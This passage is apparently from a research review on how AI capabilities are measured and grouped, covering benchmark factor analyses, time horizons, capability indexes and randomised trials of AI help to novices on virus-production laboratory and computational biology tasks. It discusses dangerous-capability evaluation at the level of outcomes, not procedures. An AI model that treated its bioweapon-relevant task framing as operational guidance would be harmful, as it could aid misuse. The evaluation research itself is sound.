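The last figure in the fall from 92% to 64% is almost uninformative because it comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average by chance. Krakauer checked the other periods by shuffling each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real relationship between the tests. Even with seven models, shuffled scores gave 64% or more about one time in 20. Krakauer could not apply this check to the last period and therefore treats that result as descriptive.

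The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has more support, and it is slightly larger when the analysis includes a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation, as companies began to train separately for code, long reasoning and tool use. There are also more ordinary explanations. The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so the earlier models had more time to diverge in overall quality, which raises correlations. Some tests were also becoming too easy for the best models, which narrows the range of scores and lowers correlations even if abilities are unchanged. Chance could also account for part of the difference, because each group had only seven or eight models.

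Krakauer also looked for smaller groups of tests. After the time trend was removed, school arithmetic and programming correlated 0.90, and competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated 0.86, but arithmetic and science correlated only 0.47. A category called "mathematics" would combine tests from different groups, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. The groups may not last, though. When Krakauer removed each period's first component instead of the time trend, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. An evaluator who merged those two tests into one category in early 2024 might have had to split it within months.

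After removing the first component from the full sample, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and interpreted them as trade-offs between skills. That interpretation is doubtful because the component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of the scores must roughly cancel out across the tests. The remaining correlations must then average close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not skills trade off.

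### The same ranking at very different levels

Models can be better at one domain than another even when their scores in the two are perfectly correlated. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

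The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. These levels are well out of date, but they show how much the same models' horizons can differ between domains. Horizons doubled every few months in most domains, including computer use, but only about every 20 months in self-driving.

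METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. On METR's reference software tasks, each doubling in length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes for software and two minutes for computer use would complete half of the 100-minute software tasks. A 100-minute computer-use task is 50 times its computer-use horizon, or 5.6 doublings. At the same rate, the odds of failure would be about 30 to 1, so the model would succeed about 3% of the time.

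According to METR, AI models' computer use was improving about as fast as their software skills but was about two years behind. Tests of the two would then rank models in the same order, and the correlation between scores could be close to 1. But a developer that used software scores to judge when models would become dangerous at operating computers would be wrong by about two years. To set a threshold, an evaluator therefore has to measure models' ability in each domain where an attack could fail.

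Part of the gap may come from the tools rather than the models. METR cites a finding from OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, that 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking is a weaker explanation for the gap on the other benchmark, where models could read the underlying code of web pages.

METR describes the individual estimates as noisy. Many benchmarks had no records of how long people took, and for some, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In video understanding, longer videos were barely harder than short ones, so a time horizon made little sense. METR listed benchmarks that test dangerous capabilities more directly, such as one on exploiting software flaws and one on laboratory protocols, only as future experiments.

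### Benchmarks closer to dangerous capabilities

Most of the factor studies use scores in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, because many models have been tested on those subjects. Research from 2026 has begun to include tests of how models handle harmful requests, and scores on those tests correlate less uniformly.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. A single factor fitted badly and explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors, which the paper labels refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, so models that scored better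 on one benchmark often scored worse on another.

A model can fail a biology test by refusing to answer, so its score depends on both its ability and how often it refuses, and these need not rise together. In tests on chemical and biological subjects, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' hazardous knowledge, their resistance to misuse and the severity of their harmful answers were only weakly to moderately related. Evaluators who want to measure ability need to prevent refusals or count them separately. Otherwise, a change in a company's refusal training will look like a change in its model's knowledge.

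*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of benchmark labels so far. It adapts Campbell and Fiske's checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, grouped under four capability labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, and seven safety labels, such as bias and refusal. The study dropped eight benchmarks because their scores were unreliable or bunched together. Two capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as closely as two with the same label, and only summarisation stood apart. Among the safety benchmarks, two tests that shared the label "bias" or "refusal" often had a correlation near zero or below it.

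Desai and colleagues also measured how much test format matters, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They compared three formats: multiple-choice questions, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When they grouped the formats into just two, tests graded by a language model and all others, the label no longer predicted agreement. For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models much like other multiple-choice tests did, but differently from free-answer tests of refusal. AI benchmarks therefore have the same problem that assessment centres had with exercises. The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later.

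Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability before comparing labels. Strong general ability can hide a real but small difference between knowledge and reasoning, just as it nearly hid the specific link in the example of the two biology tests. Their results are therefore good evidence against using raw capability scores as separate measurements, but weaker evidence that no separate abilities exist.

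Persuasion is a plausible candidate for its own category, but *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that two methods of measuring it may agree only because scores on both rise with general capability. It cites a large study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which bigger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for basic competence such as staying on topic. If this holds more widely, weak models may score low on persuasion tests mostly because they write badly.

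Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch now publishes a separate cyberattack index, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, that adds 34 of them. Epoch puts its domain indexes on the same scale as the general one, so a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. A developer could therefore use the cyber index to spot a model that is unusually good at hacking for its overall level. But Epoch also scales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the two would still rise together if models in general began to improve faster at cyberattack than at anything else.

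## Deriving categories from data and testing them on new tasks

Correlations describe scores that evaluators already have. Evaluators can test a category more strictly by hiding some of these scores, predicting them, and checking whether knowing the category improves the predictions. If "cyberattack" is a useful category, a model's hidden score on one cyberattack test should be easier to predict from its general score and its other cyberattack scores together than from its general score alone.

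In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on categories from human psychology. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tasks fell into five groups, including working memory and social reasoning. The researchers then left out one family of related models at a time and predicted its scores on each task twice, first using only a general score from the other 12 tasks, then adding the average on the other tasks in the same group.

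Grouping tasks can improve a prediction by adding information, even if the groups mean nothing. To check for this, Hou and colleagues compared their groups with all 600,600 ways of sorting 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. Their groups had no reliable advantage over random ones. With only 23 families, the study could have missed a modest advantage, but the result adds to doubts that categories designed for people suit machines.

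The difficulty of such a test depends on what the researchers hide. Single scores are the easiest to predict, because the analysis still includes the same model's other results and other models' results on the same benchmark. Predicting results for a whole hidden task, or for all the strongest models, is harder and closer to what a developer has to do, which is to judge a new model on an activity that nobody has tested.

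### Item response curves

Most of these methods use a curve from item response theory, which originated in educational testing as a way to compare students who had sat different exams. The curve gives the probability *p* that someone with ability *θ* answers a question correctly:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

- *b* is the question's difficulty. A higher value moves the whole curve towards higher abilities.
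- *a* is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises.
- *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, 0.25 for a question with four options.

On a four-option question with a discrimination of 1, someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. Someone two units more able has a 91% chance, and someone two units less able has a 34% chance. With a discrimination of 3, those last two figures become more than 99% and about 25%, so the question separates the two people much better. But it can't separate two people who are both far above its difficulty. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold therefore needs questions with high discrimination and a difficulty close to that threshold.

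Nobody knows the abilities or the question parameters in advance. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed answers.

### Epoch's general and domain indexes

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and gave each model a single capability number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index grew out of this work. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index uses the curve without a guessing term, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale, show the effect of the slope:

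| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose a model scores 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The first score alone would give an index of 140, and the second would give 150. The single index that minimises the squared errors is about 148, which is closer to the value from ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark. This method counts the gap between the two values as error, though it might reflect a real difference in skills.

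Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability number could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with both figures and tested it on the rest. In that test, the capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%. However, the capability number and the time horizon both rise with release date, which makes a strong relationship easier to get.

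Where predictions from the single number were wrong, Claude models again did better than predicted on software and worse on images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images.

The domain indexes are meant to show such differences. To calculate a mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates every model's capability using only its mathematics scores. A model needs scores on only two benchmarks to get a domain index. Epoch estimates the uncertainty by resampling each model's scores, but there is little to resample when a model has only two.

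Epoch chooses by hand which benchmarks count as mathematics, rather than deriving the category from data. The curve only converts scores on those benchmarks to a common scale. An evaluator could test the category by leaving out one mathematics benchmark and checking whether the mathematics index predicts scores on it better than the general index does. The same check would work for the cyber index.

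### Four abilities instead of one

A single ability score describes test-takers badly when they include people as well as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. An August 2026 extension of Epoch's index therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores, and includes human baselines ranging from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and an item response curve converts the weighted sum of a test-taker's abilities into a predicted score on that benchmark.

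The data were too sparse to determine four abilities without added assumptions. The average test-taker had about six scores, and different runs of the calculation produced different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a product line is usually better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on one axis.

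The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that defined them most clearly: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one. Some of that improvement probably comes from including people, because their strengths differ greatly from those of AI models.

The science axis combines tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons with graduate science questions and research-level mathematics, so it would not help someone decide whether to filter questions about pathogens. Models since 2023 score above all the human baselines on this axis. On the weapons-related biology test, for example, experts scored 61% and the best model 88%. These scores reflect how widely models can recall facts more than whether they can do research.

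The legacy axis consists mainly of older benchmarks. Eight benchmarks define it most purely, and evaluators last ran them on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so current models' positions on the axis come from the added assumptions rather than scores. An axis like this may reflect when evaluators stopped using certain tests as much as it reflects a difference in ability.

Adding up weighted abilities also lets strength in one make up for weakness in another, whereas bottleneck assessments assume it can't. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. A good fit from the additive version therefore isn't evidence against bottlenecks.

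### Predicting hard tasks from simple ones

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with the computing power used to train it. Researchers usually need to train a series of models of different sizes to find one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this cost by using 77 existing models from 21 families:

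1. They reduced the scores on standard benchmarks to three principal components. The first, a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third programming. Together they accounted for about 97%.
2. They found that, within a family, the components rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.
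3. They fitted an S-shaped curve from the components to the score on a new, harder task.

Ruan and colleagues tested the curves, typically by fitting them on 47 weaker models and using them to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even for some tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly in large models. The researchers also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released over the next few months, and the results were again good.

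In a separate test, they used only weaker models and simple benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. Programming scores had a large weight in the prediction. This suggests that a separate category for agents would have added little in 2024, although the researchers held out only a few models to test the prediction. The finding is now out of date because companies have begun to train models specifically for agent work, so two models with equal programming scores may no longer be equally good agents.

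Recent models' benchmark scores are still highly predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Using two factors gave the best predictions of hidden scores, and their final method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. The median error was 4.8 points when they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only older models' data and five scores from each new model. By comparison, running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a model's score by more than 5 points.

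Half the errors are larger than the median, and a few may be very large. These exceptions matter most for dangerous capabilities, but the median gives little information about them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly caution that a benchmark whose scores are predictable now may still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data.

### Separating capability from model size

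*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* presents Ryan Kearns's structured capabilities model, which is meant to separate a language model's capabilities from its size. It uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that earlier language models did poorly on. The subtasks include following the positions of shuffled objects, detecting sarcasm and working out who is lying.

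Scores on the subtasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Model size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Models that are unusually good for their size on one subtask therefore tend to be unusually good for their size on others.

The structured model has three steps:

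1. Kearns reverses the item response curve, replacing each score *s* with a value based on log((*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)), where *c* is the guessing rate. This stretches out differences near the bottom and top of the scale, so that straight lines fit the data better.
2. Each of five capabilities depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, plus a remainder specific to the AI model. The number five came from comparing the data with random data.
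3. Each subtask's converted score is a weighted sum of the capabilities plus an error of its own, which can absorb quirks such as confusing wording. Principal components have no such error term, so these quirks can distort the capability estimates.

An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The structured model gave three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Counting, parsing simple formulas and detecting sentiment loaded most strongly on the first factor. The second covered sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes. The third covered tasks that require keeping track of changes over several steps, and mostly the largest models could do these.

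Kearns's results only weakly support the conclusion that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for size. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion, not the allowance for size, seems to have split up the dominant factor. The three new factors also still rise with size.

The structured model fit the data well by the usual measures, though slightly worse than the version without size. Its comparative fit index was 0.978, against 0.984 (1 is perfect), and its approximation error was 0.068, against 0.062 (0 is perfect). It did better on two criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters.

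Kearns then held out one subtask at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the capabilities' weights to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask and tested the predictions on the top 20%. The table shows the average squared errors on the converted scale.

| Method | Average error | Without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
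| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Both methods that use other subtasks' scores clearly beat size alone. The difference between the two is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from one subtask, "temporal sequences". The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, which could easily happen by chance.

The hidden data in this test are also less independent than they seem. All the subtasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so a hidden subtask shares its format with the others. Kearns also kept near-duplicate models, which Ilić and Gignac had removed when they used an earlier version of the same leaderboard, so some models in the test group are probably closely related to models in the group used to set the weights.

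### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe starts with the tasks instead of the scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A written rubric defines the levels of each scale, which run from 0 to 5 according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. Simple arithmetic would rate low on quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof much higher.

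The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 models. To measure a model's quantitative reasoning, for example, they used only questions that demanded more of that ability than of any other, which makes other weaknesses a less likely cause of failure. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted a curve. The level at which the model succeeds half the time is its ability score. The researchers predict success on a new question by comparing the model's profile of 18 scores with the question's demands.

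This design avoids a weakness of factor analysis. As the ADeLe Team points out, factor analysis relies on differences between models' scores, so it cannot find an ability that all current models have or that none of them have. An evaluator who used only last year's scores would therefore miss a dangerous ability that no model had yet. A scale with levels defined in advance can include such an ability if its designers thought of it.

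*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The team reports the accuracy of its predictions as the area under a curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the AI model got right was given a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Across the 15 AI models, scores ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 for new questions from familiar tasks. For tasks left out of the analysis, they ranged from 0.732 to 0.851 and averaged about 0.80, only about 0.03 lower than the average for familiar tasks.

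Microsoft's summary gives "approximately 88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That appears to be the figure of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which falls to 0.851 on unfamiliar ones. Neither figure is a percentage of correct forecasts. The models, which include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are well behind current ones.

Good predictions do not show that these 18 scales are the right ones. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" if researchers then fit a predictive model and select the scales that help. Many other lists could apparently work about as well. Murphy made a similar argument about aptitude tests, that almost any selection of them makes a valid battery.

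A finer division can also predict well even if its extra categories add nothing. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and predicted 41 models' answers to unseen questions. The areas under the curve were 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks, far better than trivial baselines. But to justify having 35 categories, the paper would have to show that they predict better than a single mathematics score or 35 random groups of questions.

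### Using these categories to choose safeguards

The methods divide capabilities in different places because they start from different assumptions:

| Method | Source of the categories | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's domain indexes | Epoch's own sorting of benchmarks | One number is enough within a domain |
| Four-axis extension | Patterns in scores, named afterwards | Strengths make up for weaknesses |
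| Observational scaling laws | Directions in which scores vary most | New tasks draw on the same few components |
| Structured capabilities | Factors, with an allowance for size | Size acts on scores through capabilities |
| ADeLe | Scales that researchers wrote in advance | The rubrics cover what new tasks demand |

Epoch's cyber index is the easiest for a developer to act on when choosing a safeguard, because its name matches a kind of misuse, but people chose that category themselves rather than selecting it for how well it predicts. Kearns's third factor is little use here, since a filter can't block "keeping track of changes over several steps" without blocking most useful work. ADeLe's knowledge scales are also too broad, with one covering biology, chemistry, physics and astronomy together.

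ADeLe could be more useful for examining the steps of a threat model. Experts could rate each step's demands, much as job analysts do, and compare them with an AI model's profile to see where it would probably fail. Nobody would have to carry out the dangerous steps. The forecast would still depend on ADeLe's rubrics, which the researchers developed for written questions and which have no scale for handling laboratory equipment.

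Like the cyber index, factors and components can reveal a model that is unusual for its overall level, such as one whose virology score is far higher than predicted from its other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach 90% prediction intervals to their forecasts, which makes this check practical. However, one ordinary score in ten should fall outside its interval, so a developer who checks 40 benchmarks should expect about four false alarms.

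The hidden results in all this research are test scores, and predicting them accurately can leave their relationship to real events almost completely unknown. Suppose a general score correlates 0.9 with a biology benchmark, and the benchmark correlates 0.6 with how well novices using the model do in a laboratory. The correlation between the general score and the laboratory results could then be anything from 0.19 to 0.89. Narrowing that range would require laboratory results, not predictions of more benchmarks.

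## Randomised trials of AI help in biology

Biology tests lack an outcome to check them against, but a randomised trial can supply part of one. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results too large for chance to explain must come from the models. Researchers call this improvement from AI help uplift. Uplift is still a proxy for harm, but it is a closer one than a benchmark score because a person does the physical work in most biological threat models.

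Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI. Evaluators can then see whether users merely pass on the model's answers, improve them or lose part of their value. They propose measuring uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so a rise from 10% to 20% is an uplift of 2. They argue that this ratio makes different tasks comparable, but its maximum depends on the task. If 55% of people succeed without AI, uplift can't exceed about 1.8, well below 5, their example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. They also suggest checking how well results on each harmless task predict performance on similar tasks, and requiring a correlation above about 0.5.

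### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest hands-on trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research group Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants at most.

The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus produced in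 the trial was harmless.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment to groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

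The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely for these models and users.

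The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, all except cloning. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the probability of such a gap by chance was 2.5%. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and cell culture was one of several tasks compared. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

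Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any gain was 85.5%. The estimate is more precise because the model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. Evaluators make the same assumption when they treat hands-on biology as one category. If AI helps with cell culture but not with cloning, the combined estimate is inaccurate for both.

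The results were more consistent when the researchers counted intermediate steps. They divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. This is not in itself evidence of greater danger, because an attacker who stops halfway has no weapon. But people who get further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, and measuring progress can reveal a change in the models before completion rates do.

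The trial also tested the planners' beliefs about where novices fail. The planners had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. Cloning and virus production proved much harder than expected. A bottleneck assessment based on the same expectations could have focused on a step that most novices complete anyway.

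### Gains on the computer

In a second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks that needed only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were of the same generation as those in Active Site's study and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

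The study's best-known result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without it. The figure is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) shows. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high. The 4.16 is therefore not directly comparable with Active Site's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates.

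Only part of the study was randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with science backgrounds and some programming experience to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding task. Ten others, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating keeps differences between individuals from affecting the comparison, but with ten people it is hard to say how far the result applies to others.

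AI help raised scores on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology design problem, on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers gave every participant the paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this removed the models' main advantage, finding the right source. If so, how much AI helps with a task depends heavily on what the person has already been given. This result is less clear than the others, however, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

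### Written, computational and hands-on work

The two studies suggest dividing biology into written knowledge, computational design and hands-on work. The table shows two results for each. The last column is the figure with AI divided by the figure without it.

| Kind of work | Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 5.4 |
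| Written | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 4.0 |
| Computational | DNA fragment design | 17% | 78% | 4.7 |
| Computational | Long virology problem | 58% | 53% | 0.9 |
| Hands-on | Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Hands-on | Core laboratory sequence | 7% | 5% | 0.8 |

AI made a large difference on the written questions but little measurable difference in laboratory work. On both written tests in the table, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet (22% and 31%). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

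The ratios exaggerate the contrast, because the one for cell culture can't exceed 1.8. Odds ratios, which have no upper limit, are about 1.8 for cell culture (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 3.5) and 4.16 for the computer tasks (2.63 to 6.87). The intervals overlap slightly, so a real difference is likely but not certain.

Even if the difference is real, the kind of work may not be the cause. The laboratory participants had up to 156 hours and unlimited attempts, and they could see when their cells had died and start again, whereas someone answering a multiple-choice question gets no such feedback. The participants also differed, both between the studies and within the computer-based study, where people without a science background answered the written questions and people with one did the coding. Comparing written with computational work in that study therefore also means comparing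 two groups of people. The models are a less likely cause because they were nearly the same in both studies, although Active Site's participants used them without the safety classifiers.

The results of the two computational tasks differ from each other as much as those of written and hands-on work do. An evaluator would conclude that AI transforms computational biology if they had only the fragment design result, but that it does nothing if they had only the result of the long problem. Two tasks can't establish a category, particularly when one had faulty instructions. A better test of the division would have the same people do several tasks of each kind, with and without AI, and check whether the gains are more alike within a kind than between kinds.

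### Why high scores gave so little help

Before the laboratory trial began, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026). Most experts had expected a larger effect on novices than the trial found. There are several explanations, with different implications for what a biology score means.

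The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Outside experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed it. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate gain, but it is less likely to have missed a fourfold or fivefold gain, such as those on the written tests.

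Another possibility is that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. This could also explain the large uplift in the computer-based study, whose participants could paste the expert's question into a model. If so, a benchmark may predict uplift well only for people who can describe their problem. The review mentioned above similarly suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than complete novices.

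The models may also have been able to help more than they did. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. In the computer-based study, models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Assisted novices clearly beat the best model alone on only one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (28% against 21%), and a few participants had found that benchmark's questions online.

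Some evidence counts against this explanation. People who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. That comparison isn't randomised, though, and people in difficulty may ask for more help, which would hide a benefit. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things.

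### Bad advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, suggests that the models' own mistakes were a large part of the reason for the laboratory result. Many people had attributed the result to participants' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. The reanalysis draws on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose a suitable method and pick the right materials from a supplied set. They could do both entirely on a computer.

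The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

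The share who failed at the physical stage therefore falls from 79% to 59%. The 59% figure may still be misleading, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the physical work. The counts cover only people who had AI, so they can't show how many more would have succeeded with better advice. But this "hands-on" task included a computational step, and about half of those who attempted that step failed it. Grouping the failures by task makes them look like poor laboratory skill, even though many of them belong with computational design when grouped by ability.

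They also make that second category harder to defend. In the computer-based study, models of the same generation raised novices' scores on fragment design from 17% to 78%. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong advice on a task that sounds closely related. The participants in the first study could program, and their task came with a precise specification. Either difference might explain the result. A developer that relied on the benchmark would have expected much better advice than the laboratory participants received.

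Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that lack of laboratory experience was never a strong defence against misuse, since the simplest route needs only basic skills. The high success rate in cell culture supports their argument, but the results for the core sequence do not, because about 94% of participants failed to complete it, with or without AI. Real attackers would face further obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project.

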